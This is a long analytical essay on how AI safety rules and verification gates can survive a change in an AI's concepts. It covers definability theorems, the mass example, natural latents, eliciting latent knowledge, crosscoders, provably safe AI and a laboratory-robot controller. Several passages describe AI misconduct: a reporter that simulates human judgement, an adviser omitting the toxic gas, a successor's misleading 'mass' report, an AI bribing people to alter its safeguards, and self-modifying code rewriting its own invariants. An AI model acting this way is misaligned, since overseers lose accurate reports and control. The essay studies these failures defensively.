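Beth's definability theorem shows that a definition must exist in a large class of cases. Van Benthem's *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026) states it for a theory T that contains a vocabulary L and one further term P. A model of T is any structure in which T is true. T implicitly defines P if any two models with the same objects and the same interpretation of L also have the same interpretation of P, so that the facts in L determine P. By the theorem, if T implicitly defines P, then T implies an explicit definition of P in terms of L. The theorem applies to first-order logic, whose quantifiers range over objects but not over properties.

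The University of Colorado's *Three classical theorems* illustrates this with the real numbers. Suppose a theory describes addition and multiplication but has no symbol for "less than". We can add the symbol with axioms for how it behaves, such as "if a < b, then a + c < b + c". These axioms leave only one possible ordering, so by Beth's theorem there must be a definition. One is

a < b ↔ there is a z other than 0 such that a + z² = b

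For example, 3 < 5 because z can be the square root of 2.

Padoa's method shows that a term P has no definition in L by finding two models that agree on L but disagree on P. For example, the fragile pipe under de Blanc's corridor could run under the third or the fourth square without any change to the squares and moves, so no formula about the squares and moves can define "above the pipe".

For a gate, the main limitation is that T must contain both vocabularies. A successor's theory of blood pressure and oxygen doesn't mention serious harm. Someone has to add statements that connect the two vocabularies, and Beth's theorem yields a definition only if those statements are strong enough. Van Benthem also describes a version for translation between two languages, which assumes a transformation that converts each situation described in one language into a situation described in the other. If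 the transformation has a first-order description and settles every basic fact in the old language, each old formula has a translation. But designers must first find such a transformation, which is most of the work of translating the old rules.

A definition may also be too complicated for anyone to understand. Van Benthem raises this point in a debate about whether explicit definitions reduce one field to another, but it matters for supervision too. The hospital's doctors can't tell whether a definition a million symbols long describes serious harm, even though a computer can check a proof that uses it.

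In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, David Lewis argues that the connecting statements, which philosophers call bridge laws, needn't be separate assumptions, because they can follow from the new theory together with definitions of the old terms. On his approach, an old term refers to whatever plays the role that the old theory described. The diamond maker's carbon atoms, for example, would be whatever forms the right chemical bonds, and nuclear physics would identify what that is. A system could then work out the translation itself. This is the best case for keeping a goal through a change of ontology, provided that exactly one thing in the new theory plays the role.

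*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) sorts changes of ontology by how hard they are to bridge. The easiest have a simple bridge law. Harder cases arise when many different things can play the same role, as when different brain states produce pain in people and in chimpanzees. Pärnpuu doubts that bridge laws can handle these cases. A long list of brain states would still define pain, but a rule based on it wouldn't protect an animal whose brain states weren't on the list. Pärnpuu considers a change from Newton's physics to Einstein's the hardest kind, because the new theory gives concepts such as mass a different content.

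### Two successors to Newtonian mass

In Newton's physics, a body's mass is the same at every speed, and its momentum is its mass times its velocity. No quantity in the theory of relativity has both properties. A body with rest mass m, moving at speed v, has momentum γmv, where c is the speed of light and

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

The rest mass m stays the same at every speed, but multiplying it by the velocity v doesn't give the momentum. The relativistic mass γm does give the momentum when multiplied by v, but it grows with speed. Hartry Field used this example in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change* (Rivadulla, 2004), Field concluded that Newton's word "mass" only partially denoted each of the two quantities.

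Suppose designers who know only Newton's physics give an AI the rule "keep total mass below 1 kg". The AI later adopts relativity and considers launching a body with a rest mass of 0.9 kg.

| Speed | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.9 kg, permitted | 0.905 kg, permitted |
| 0.9c | 0.9 kg, permitted | 2.06 kg, forbidden |

The two readings agree up to about 0.44c and disagree above it. The old rule doesn't settle which one to use, because the people who wrote it thought there was only one quantity. A gate could prove that the AI obeys either reading, but it couldn't prove from the old rule which reading is right.

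Rivadulla rejects Field's conclusion. He argues that mass in relativity is rest mass, which has the same value for every observer, so the word kept its reference when the theory changed. He cites John Earman, who replied to Field in 1977 that there was strong evidence for identifying Newtonian mass with rest mass. Okun's *The Concept of Mass* (1989) also holds that modern relativity has only one mass, which doesn't vary with velocity. Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass* defends relativistic mass, which does vary with velocity, on the grounds that mass measures how strongly a body resists acceleration. Rivadulla's position matches how most physicists use the word today, and it is a good reason for the gate to prefer rest mass as the translation.

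However, it doesn't settle what the rule means, because the rule limits *total* mass. Suppose two bodies, each with a rest mass of 0.45 kg, fly in opposite directions at 0.9c. Their rest masses add up to 0.9 kg. But the rest mass of the pair as a single system follows from its total energy E and total momentum p:

m = √(E²/c² − p²)/c

The two momenta cancel, so p is 0, and the formula gives 2.06 kg. Newton's physics didn't distinguish the sum of the parts' masses from the mass of the whole, so "mass" is still ambiguous even if everyone agrees that it means rest mass.

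Even if the AI obeyed every reading of the rule at once, someone would still have to choose an observer, because relativistic mass depends on who measures it. A 0.9 kg paperweight on a desk has a relativistic mass of 2.06 kg for an observer who flies past at 0.9c. Which reading is stricter also depends on whether the rule sets a maximum or a minimum. If it required at least 1 kg of ballast, relativistic mass would be the more permissive reading.

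The choice may also depend on what the rule was for. The sum of the rest masses is sensible if the rule was meant to limit how much material the AI stores, but neither quantity works if it was meant to limit the damage from a collision. Even under the relativistic reading, the body could reach 0.44c, where its kinetic energy equals about two megatons of TNT. The designers had probably assumed that nothing would move that fast, and the rule depended on this unstated assumption.

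A gate can still prove that the AI obeys the old rule if it limits the AI to cases where the readings agree. Suppose the AI must keep the sum of the rest masses below 0.99 kg and the speed of every part below 0.1c relative to the laboratory. At such speeds γ is less than 1.0051, so the total relativistic mass stays below 0.996 kg. The rest mass of the whole system can't be greater than this, so the AI obeys the old rule on every reading discussed here. The physicists' point that Newton's theory is a limiting case of Einstein's is therefore useful in practice, even if it doesn't settle the philosophers' dispute. However, the AI can't use its new physics at high speeds until someone decides what the rule should mean there.

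### Concepts that another model must contain

Designers could also choose concepts that are likely to survive a change of model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) identifies conditions that guarantee one agent's concept can be translated into another's. The two agents, Alice and Bob, have probabilistic models of the same world. Each model contains latent variables, which are quantities the agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it observes.

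Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to them, and each agent's latent variables fully explain how the two observations are related. Alice's latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

- mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent;
- redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

For example, suppose the hospital takes two blood samples from a patient at the same moment. Either sample gives the drug concentration almost exactly, and once the concentration is known, the remaining measurement errors are unrelated. The drug concentration is then approximately a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas, which one can estimate from any large enough part of the gas.

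A natural latent Λ in Alice's model is provably always a function of Bob's latent variables, whatever those are. Each of the two observations alone determines Λ, so they share all the information in it. Bob's latent variables account for everything the observations share, so they must contain this information too.

They also prove that no other kind of latent variable offers this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once X₁ is given, nothing about the relation between the two observations is left to explain. So if Alice's variable is a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂, so it satisfies the redundancy condition.

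The conditions needn't hold exactly. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of uncertainty. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ and redundancy by at most ε₂, the average uncertainty about Λ given Bob's latent variables is at most

ε₁ + 2ε₂

In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly determines which side was more common in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The coin's bias must therefore also nearly determine it, leaving at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

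This improves on comparing two small models by trial and error, because the guarantee covers models nobody has seen yet. Before an upgrade, the designers could check whether the concepts in their rules are natural latents. But the guarantee leaves out much of what a gate needs.

An average error of 0.12 bits may be far too large for a safety rule. In the earlier hospital example, 100 of 10,000 orders were dangerous, so the total uncertainty about whether a random order is dangerous is only about 0.08 bits. A translation that gave no information about danger would still be within the 0.12-bit limit. For rare harms, the errors have to be much smaller than those in the coin example.

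The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree on the probabilities of the observations, but a hospital usually upgrades its predictor to get different, more accurate predictions. The theorem still applies to observations on which the old and new predictors agree, such as the relation between two blood samples, but not to the new drug interaction that only the successor can predict.

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't identify it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that Bob uses the concept. If Bob's latent variable is the complete reading of the first blood sample, anyone can calculate the drug concentration from it, but Bob may never do that calculation when he makes decisions.

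Some important concepts probably aren't natural latents. A stroke may be obvious in a brain scan and leave no clear sign in a blood test, so "serious harm" fails the redundancy condition for those two observations. Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that different minds often arrive at similar concepts anyway. Young children learn a word from a few examples, and researchers can sometimes combine parts of separately trained neural networks. This evidence makes translation more plausible for common concepts, but doesn't guarantee it for the ones a particular rule needs.

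### A translator that passes every test

If the right translation exists but nobody knows it, engineers might train a program to find it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu analysed this approach in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the video would look normal, but the predictor's internal state might contain the information that the diamond was gone.

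The engineers want a second program, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train the reporter on cases in which people know the answer. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- A direct translator finds what the predictor's state implies about the diamond and reports it.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

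People can judge every training case correctly, so both reporters give the same answers in training. They differ when the thief fools the camera, which is when the owner most needs the truth. Collecting more cases that people can judge doesn't help, since both reporters get those right too. As in Padoa's method, two interpretations of "the diamond is in the vault" agree on all the available evidence, so the evidence doesn't determine which one the reporter has learned.

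If engineers favour the simpler reporter, they could end up with a human simulator instead of the direct translator they want. A direct translator may have to decode a very large and sophisticated predictor, while a human simulator needs only a model of how people interpret videos.

In 2022, some researchers asked what would follow if this problem had an automatic solution. They considered a method that takes a predictor and correct answers to a limited set of easy cases, and produces a reporter that is guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no". The reporter is also guaranteed to answer "yes" correctly in at least one case outside the easy set. This resembles a gate that never accepts an unsafe change and rejects some harmless ones, but still accepts some new ones.

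Engineers could apply such a method to its own results. Suppose people label 1,000 easy cases, and the reporter gives a correct "yes" in at least one further case. The engineers add that case to the training data and run the method again, which produces a reporter that goes beyond the enlarged set. Enough repetitions would settle cases far beyond any that people could label. The researchers found this suspicious, because some hard cases seem to depend on human values, and the original 1,000 answers contained only objective facts.

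They illustrated the worry with an operation that turns a dog's entire body into its mirror image. Every organ works, so a reporter might answer "yes" to "Is the dog healthy?" But the molecules in the dog's body now have the opposite handedness from those in its food, so the dog starves. Turning the dog around on the table does not harm it, and a mirror-image diamond is as good as the original. To know which changes matter, the reporter would need to know what people value in dogs and in diamonds.

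The argument isn't an impossibility proof and wasn't presented as one. Critics objected that a reporter needn't answer every question. It could reply "ambiguous" to strange cases, and a planner could choose actions whose results are clearly acceptable. Another objection was that the guarantee of further progress becomes a stronger assumption as the range of cases grows. If the range includes cases in which the question has no clear meaning, there was never much reason to believe that the method could guarantee that progress. The process might also stop at a modest set of cases that follow safely from the original ones.

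These objections convincingly rebut the claim that automatic translation must lead to an all-knowing reporter. They help less with the mirrored dog, because the reporter has to recognize that something important has changed before it can reply "ambiguous". A person who had never heard of molecular handedness would see only a healthy dog.

### Matching features before and after training

Engineers can also look for translations by comparing a neural network's internal activity before and after further training, which researchers call model diffing. The crosscoder, a tool for this that researchers at Anthropic described in 2024, learns a single list of features for both versions of the network. Each feature corresponds to one direction in the old version's internal activity and another in the new version's. A feature counts as shared if its direction is strong in both versions, and as new if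 its direction in the old version is close to zero.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in 2025 that this classification can be misleading. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, they compared Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, before and after it was trained to chat. Crosscoders trained in the standard way labelled many features as new even though the original model also had them. Crosscoders trained with a different method made this mistake far less often and still found features that seemed specific to the chat version, including several related to refusing requests.

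A gate can treat a feature shared by the old predictor and its successor as a candidate translation. If the old predictor had a feature for dangerous drug interactions, the crosscoder may show engineers where to look for it in the successor. This helps when they don't know how the successor represents a concept, and it can also alert them that a concept in one of their rules has disappeared.

But a match is only statistical evidence that two features represent the same concept. Suppose the old feature responds to 100 of 10,000 orders and the new one responds to 99 of those 100. The two look almost identical, but the missed order may be one that kills a patient. A match also doesn't show that the successor uses the concept in the same way. The successor may recognize an interaction but no longer consider it when approving orders. And if a feature is new, the old version has nothing to match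 it with. The comparison can reveal the new concept, but people still have to decide how the old rule applies to it.

### Letting the goal change slowly

Trying to keep a goal exactly the same may be a mistake. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) suggests that a self-modifying AI could have metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change. Some would keep the main goals stable, while others would allow "moderated goal evolution", in which the goals can keep changing but only at a modest pace.

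Goertzel doubts that fixed rules can control an AI at or above the human level. A system's adaptable parts will often find ways around the fixed ones. The AI may also persuade or bribe people to change supposedly unchangeable components. Having several AIs watch one another helps only if they have suitable motives. Human goals are ambiguous and keep developing, so an exact copy of them might not be consistent. This last reason matters especially when an AI's ontology changes, because the meaning of a goal can change even if its wording doesn't.

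The proposal for stable goals uses the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the rule that turns the current goals into the next ones, and let d measure the distance between two sets of goals. Suppose there is a number k below 1 such that, for all x and y,

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ k · d(x, y)

Then repeated revisions converge to a single set of goals that F leaves unchanged. The total change is also limited. If the first revision moves the goals by a distance of 1 and k is 0.9, all the revisions together move them by at most 10.

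This is a stronger safeguard than a limit on each step, but it means the final goals depend on the revision rule F and not on where the system started. For example, if a goal is a single number g and F(g) = 0.5g + 5, the goal ends up at 10 whether the designers set it to 0 or to 100. Designers who want their original goal to survive therefore have to build it into F, where it needs the same protection as before.

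For goals that continue to evolve, Goertzel also uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that certain continuous processes have a fixed point but doesn't give a general way to find it. Limiting the pace of change doesn't by itself limit the total change, just as small losses added up over the hospital's series of upgrades. Goertzel's hybrid version would allow gradual change when conditions seem favourable and return to stable goals when there is too much uncertainty. That seems sensible, but Goertzel acknowledges that the proofs are only sketches and that the approach is unlikely to give absolute guarantees.

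Moderated change also requires translation, because the system has to measure how close a new goal is to the old one. If one goal refers to orders and the other to continuous infusions, that measurement requires a judgement about how orders correspond to infusions. In Goertzel's most flexible version, the way the system measures distance also changes gradually, so a large change in the goals could look small.

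### Who can judge a translation?

Some parts of a translation can be checked without judging meaning. A proof checker can confirm that a definition is conservative, and engineers can test whether it agrees with the old term on past cases. Milawa's gate needed only checks of this kind, because every new checker had to be judged against the original definition of a proof. For the rule about mass, a gate could prove that all the readings agree at low speeds.

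Outside that range, somebody has to decide what the old rule should mean. The old system can't, because it lacks the concepts that describe the new cases. The successor has those concepts, but it is the system the gate is supposed to check. To rely on the successor's translation, the gate would have to establish that the successor correctly judges what the designers cared about and notices every difference that matters. The proposal to check only safety was attractive because it seemed to avoid having to assess such demanding reasoning.

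Judging one translation is easier than judging a system's reasoning in general, so the problem is only partly circular. A physicist can explain the two kinds of mass in a few minutes, and the designers can then choose a rule without knowing how the AI discovered relativity. Their choice extends the old rule rather than proving what it always meant, but that is enough for many purposes.

The designers' approval is enough only if they are told about the relevant difference between the old and new concepts. Suppose a successor plans to launch a body at 0.9c and truthfully reports that the body's rest mass is 0.9 kg, calling it simply "mass". Designers who knew only Newton's physics would approve the launch, and the report would give them no reason to ask about relativistic mass.

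## Can the rules be written without using the system's own concepts?

The designers who approved the launch at 0.9c relied on the successor's report about "mass". They wouldn't have needed that report if their rule had limited something they could measure themselves, such as the speed of anything that leaves the laboratory. A rule like this applies at the boundary between the system and the world. People choose what to measure and own the instruments, and the successor can reason with any concepts.

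The main reply to the translation problem is to write rules that don't refer to the system's own concepts, so they don't need to be translated. The travel assistant's payment routine, Simplex and the fighter jet's collision avoidance already work this way. Researchers have proposed extending the idea to AI systems in general.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose surrounding an AI with three separate components:

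- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world and how uncertain that description is;
- a safety specification, which states in the world model's terms which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI's outputs reach the world only after the verifier approves them, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how developers trained the AI or whether anyone can interpret it. The guarantee also still holds after an upgrade to an AI with a new ontology, as long as the three components stay the same.

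The world model is necessary because most rules people care about are about outcomes. The rule "the controller never switches the heater on when the thermometer reads above 70 °C" involves only inputs and outputs, so a verifier can check it from the controller's code. Whether the liquid never gets hotter than 80 °C also depends on how heaters and liquids behave.

Engineers can write the world model by hand or use machine learning. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide. They place a learned simulator that nobody can interpret near the bottom and models that experts have fully audited much higher. An uninterpretable simulator would also bring back the translation problem, because someone would have to find "harm" among the simulator's own concepts.

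In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) extend the idea to hardware. They want computer chips to run only "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Dangerous machines such as drones and DNA synthesizers would check for compliance before acting. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI. AI could write the code and the proofs but not the proof checker, which for the proof language MetaMath can be as short as 300 lines.

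Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property can't be proved, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. But a missing proof shows only that the axioms permit a violation in some possible world. If the axioms don't state that the thermometer works, one such world contains a broken thermometer, although the real thermometer may work. The theorem therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that the designers haven't written down enough to guarantee safety.

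### One rule for a laboratory robot

Suppose a chemistry laboratory has a robot that plans its own experiments. An AI planner chooses the reagents and temperatures, and a small controller operates the heater and pumps. The planner can act only by sending requests to the controller. The laboratory wants to guarantee that the liquid in the reaction vessel never gets hotter than 80 °C, because the seal may fail above that temperature.

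The controller reads a thermometer in the liquid once a second, weighs the liquid, and identifies each reagent by the code on its bottle. It accepts only reagents from an approved list. In each run it requires at least 500 grams of liquid and adds at most 0.1 moles of reagent. The world model consists of a few numbers:

- The thermometer is wrong by at most 1 °C.
- The heater warms the liquid by at most 0.5 °C in a second.
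- After the heater switches off, the heat stored in it warms the liquid by at most another 3 °C.
- The approved reagents release at most 50,000 joules per mole, or 5,000 joules in a run.
- Warming 500 grams of the liquid by 1 °C takes at least 2,100 joules, so the reaction adds at most 5,000/2,100, or about 2.4 °C.

The controller switches the heater on for the next second only if the thermometer reads 73.1 °C or less. In the worst case, the temperature then reaches

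73.1 + 1 + 0.5 + 3 + 2.4 = 80 °C

The proof is another invariance argument. The heater runs only if the last reading was at most 73.1 °C, so the sum covers everything that can still warm the liquid. If the reading is higher, the heater stays off until the liquid cools. The liquid starts at room temperature, so no sequence of requests can heat it above 80 °C. As in Simplex, the proof holds for any planner.

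The proof assumes that the thermometer stays accurate and stays in the liquid, that the liquid is well mixed, and that the heater switch never sticks. It also assumes that the bottles contain what their codes indicate, that the table of reaction heats is complete, and that the planner can't reprogram the controller. Engineers have to establish these facts by inspection, calibration and experiment. Tegmark and Omohundro are particularly concerned about sensors, since much of the security of such hardware depends on them. They suggest devices that erase their own cryptographic keys when they detect tampering.

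### A reaction that is missing from the table

Suppose an upgraded planner finds that two approved reagents, heated slowly at a certain acidity, react in a way that no chemist has recorded. The reaction releases five times as much heat as the table allows, so it can warm the liquid by 11.9 °C instead of 2.4 °C, and the worst case rises to 89.5 °C. The proof contains no logical mistake, but one of its premises is false, so the robot can break the rule.

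Or suppose the new reaction releases little heat but produces a toxic gas. The liquid stays below 80 °C and the robot obeys every rule. The laboratory approved the two reagents because it believed that no mixture of them was dangerous, and the specification doesn't mention gas. Stating rules at the boundary keeps the meaning of their terms fixed, but it doesn't make them cover dangers that the people who wrote them didn't know about.

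Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the world model's unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step a second and ε equal to one in a million, the guarantee is about 92% for a day but only about 7% for thirty days. A capable planner's ε is also hard to know. A chemist who repeats standard procedures will rarely encounter an unrecorded reaction, but a planner that searches for better procedures may choose one that relies on an unrecorded reaction because it works better than anything in the table. An error rate measured in ordinary use may therefore be far too low.

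They also recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. In the laboratory, stored heat and known reactions can warm the liquid by at most 5.4 °C once the heater is off. If the reading rises by 8 °C, thermometer error can't explain the difference, and the controller can stop the pumps and start the cooling. This would control the hot reaction if the cooling is fast enough. It wouldn't detect the toxic gas unless the laboratory had installed a detector for it.

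### Can people model the world accurately enough?

Critics argued in 2024 that a proof applies to symbols, so a guarantee about a physical machine at best covers an approximation of it over a short time. They pointed out that drones and DNA synthesizers don't come with proofs that they can't cause harm, although such proofs would have been valuable long before advanced AI. Biology is especially difficult. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, estimates that about 40% of the RNA in humans is unknown, and mentions newly discovered RNA in the gut whose function nobody really understands. If the laboratory's rule was that the robot's products never harm anyone, its world model would have to cover the effects of such RNA before biologists had worked them out.

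Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. They add that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good point, because a chemist can look at the robot's table of reaction heats and object to a particular entry, which is harder to do with a general assurance that the robot is safe.

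Their other reply is less convincing. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, so if AI becomes that dangerous, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But this shows only that the AI could have such a model. The model would use the AI's own concepts, and people would have to translate it before using it to check the AI.

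An approximate model can still be very useful. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. But an AI, unlike a bridge, might search for conditions that its designers overlooked.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Goertzel's objection that a safety proof based on current physics may lose its relevance when physics is next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate within certain domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them. The speed limit of 0.1c in the example about mass is such a requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells that someone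 has to observe. For a laboratory robot, then, unknown chemistry and biology are a much greater problem than unknown fundamental physics.

The model also describes people. Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving each person a set of possible behaviours and proving that the rule holds for all of them. This works well for the robot, whose designers can assume that someone may open the laboratory door at any moment, but badly for rules about influence. If the model allows people to respond to a message in any way, some response will lead to harm, so the verifier can't prove any message safe. Limiting the model to realistic responses requires a reliable theory of how people react to what they read.

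### A research programme moves towards software

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), originally directed by Dalrymple. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes nine research teams that were to develop quantitative safety guarantees. The programme also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", which checks its outputs in roughly the way described above.

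The programme has since stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that it did so because general models had advanced faster than expected and he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without the programme's help. In May 2026, the new director, Ammann, described in *Safeguarded AI* moving the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely.

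ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It is instead giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code in Android devices, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. The earlier projects continue to their scheduled end, and the whole programme finishes in late 2027.

ARIA's stated reasons for this are the speed of AI progress, the urgency of cybersecurity, and companies making high-risk AI openly available, so it isn't evidence that proofs about physical systems failed. Ammann still hopes to apply the approach to energy grids and medical devices later, but the new projects will mostly test it on software and computer hardware, which are much easier to model than a chemical reaction or a human body.

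Formal verification has already produced strong results for software. Ammann cites an American defence programme whose formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Proofs like these used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

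Finding proofs is therefore becoming the easiest part of the proposal. As Ammann points out, trust then depends mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. An AI could probably produce the proof about the robot's temperature quickly, but the proof wouldn't show that a reaction was missing from the table.

### Harms that no instrument measures

Rules against deception or the loss of human control are hard to specify, even before anyone tries to verify them. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would depend on the chatbot's beliefs, and verifying it would require a reliable way to extract them.

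Designers can replace "harm" in the rules with something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but the system may then find ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm. Designers can also write most of the specification in logic and use a neural network to decide whether a word like "harm" applies. If they keep that network unchanged when they upgrade the AI, the upgrade doesn't change the rule. But they still don't know how the network will classify cases unlike its training examples, and a more capable system is more likely to produce such cases.

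Boundary rules can cover parts of these harms. The laboratory can require every temperature in the robot's reports to match the controller's log, which rules out one kind of lie. The robot could still report truthfully that the liquid stayed below 80 °C and not mention the gas. Engineers can also build a switch that cuts the robot's power within a second, and prove a good deal about how it works. But people can lose control because they don't know when to press the switch, or because they depend on the robot too much to turn it off, and there is no agreed physical measure of either problem.

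A stricter rule than necessary may be easier to state. The laboratory could let the robot communicate only by choosing from a menu of 1,024 fixed reports. Each choice carries at most 10 bits of information, which leaves little room for persuasion or for explaining a discovery.

### The cost of narrow rules

The robot's approved list shows how quickly the testing needed for such restrictions grows. With 20 reagents, chemists have to test 190 pairs for dangerous reactions, and 1,140 groups of three if they want to check those too. One more reagent adds 20 pairs and 190 groups of three. The laboratory may have wanted a cleverer planner mainly to work with substances that aren't on the list yet.

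The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* favours using AI to build verified tools, but argues that offering them instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the burden to fall over time, because checking each new AI system should take little work once people have a good specification and good verification methods. That is true of the temperature rule, which needs no new proof when the planner changes, but less true of the approved list, where every extension requires new experiments.

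This objection is strongest for open-ended research and much weaker when the goal is to guard a particular dangerous machine. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could still fill nearly all of its customers' orders.

### Rules stored in code that the system can rewrite

The controller's limit of 73.1 °C protects the laboratory only while the planner can't change it. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) examines what happens when a rule is part of a self-modifying program. Each program in the paper contains a complete description of its own code. It simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and produces a modified successor.

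They argue that some series of modifications can rewrite any part of such a program, including the part that does the rewriting, while keeping the program able to modify itself. To replace the rewriting part, the program first stores a new version as inactive data, then hands control to it, and finally overwrites the old version. A safety invariant stored in the program's own code is therefore not unconditionally protected. The program could contain an evaluator that rejects any change to the invariant, but it can rewrite the evaluator too.

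The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything, together with modification procedures chosen to reach the desired code. Under the paper's definitions, each program has exactly one successor, and a program whose procedure always returns it unchanged never rewrites anything. The proof therefore shows only that every part of the code can be rewritten in principle, not that a program with a sound gate would ever remove its rule. If the gate protects itself as well as the rule, the rule persists for as long as the gate works as designed.

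A programming error, a hardware fault or an attacker could break that condition, so Zhang, Yuan and Zhang are right to recommend enforcing the rules somewhere the program cannot write. They describe human and institutional oversight as the only enforcement of this kind available now. That seems too pessimistic for narrow rules, since the planner also cannot write to a separate controller with read-only memory.

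Moving a rule outside the system prevents the system from rewriting it, but doesn't fix what people left out, such as the missing reaction. The controller will enforce the temperature limit correctly while the toxic gas fills the room, because its program contains nothing about gas.

### Rejecting upgrades with unfamiliar concepts

Rules that depend on what the system expects or intends can't be moved to the boundary, so the gate has to examine the system's own concepts to check them. A cautious laboratory could then reject any upgrade whose relevant concepts don't match the specification. This would rule out a successor that had lost a concept the rules mention, or one that used a new concept missing from the specification to make decisions the rules cover.

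Under this policy, people's existing tests, translations and approvals continue to apply, and people never have to supervise decisions made in terms they don't know. If a new planner sorts reactions into categories that no chemist recognizes, the laboratory keeps the old planner until someone can explain the categories.

The protection is only as good as the method for matching concepts. Tools such as crosscoders can miss a match, which makes the gate reject a harmless upgrade, or report a false one, which may lead it to accept a dangerous upgrade.

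Even with perfect matching, the policy would block many of the upgrades people want most. It would accept a planner that does the same chemistry faster, but reject one that discovered a new kind of catalyst. It can also make the laboratory less safe. A planner that knows about the toxic gas can avoid producing it, while the old planner may mix the two reagents because it doesn't know what will happen.

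A compromise is to run the new planner as an adviser with no access to the pumps. Suppose it reports the reaction that releases five times the expected heat. Chemists can test the claim with a tiny amount behind a shield, add the reaction to the table and recalculate the heater's limit:

80 − 1 − 0.5 − 3 − 11.9 = 63.6 °C

With the lower limit, the rule against exceeding 80 °C holds even if the reaction occurs. Fulton and Platzer's method similarly revises a model and its proof together. The specification then grows only as fast as people can check new discoveries, which may be too slow for a laboratory whose competitors install every upgrade immediately.

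This works for chemistry because an experiment can settle whether two reagents react. It works less well when a new concept changes what counts as a person or as harm, since no experiment can settle that. The laboratory also depends on what the adviser chooses to report. If the adviser reports the extra heat but not the gas, the chemists will discover the gas only if their own tests detect it.
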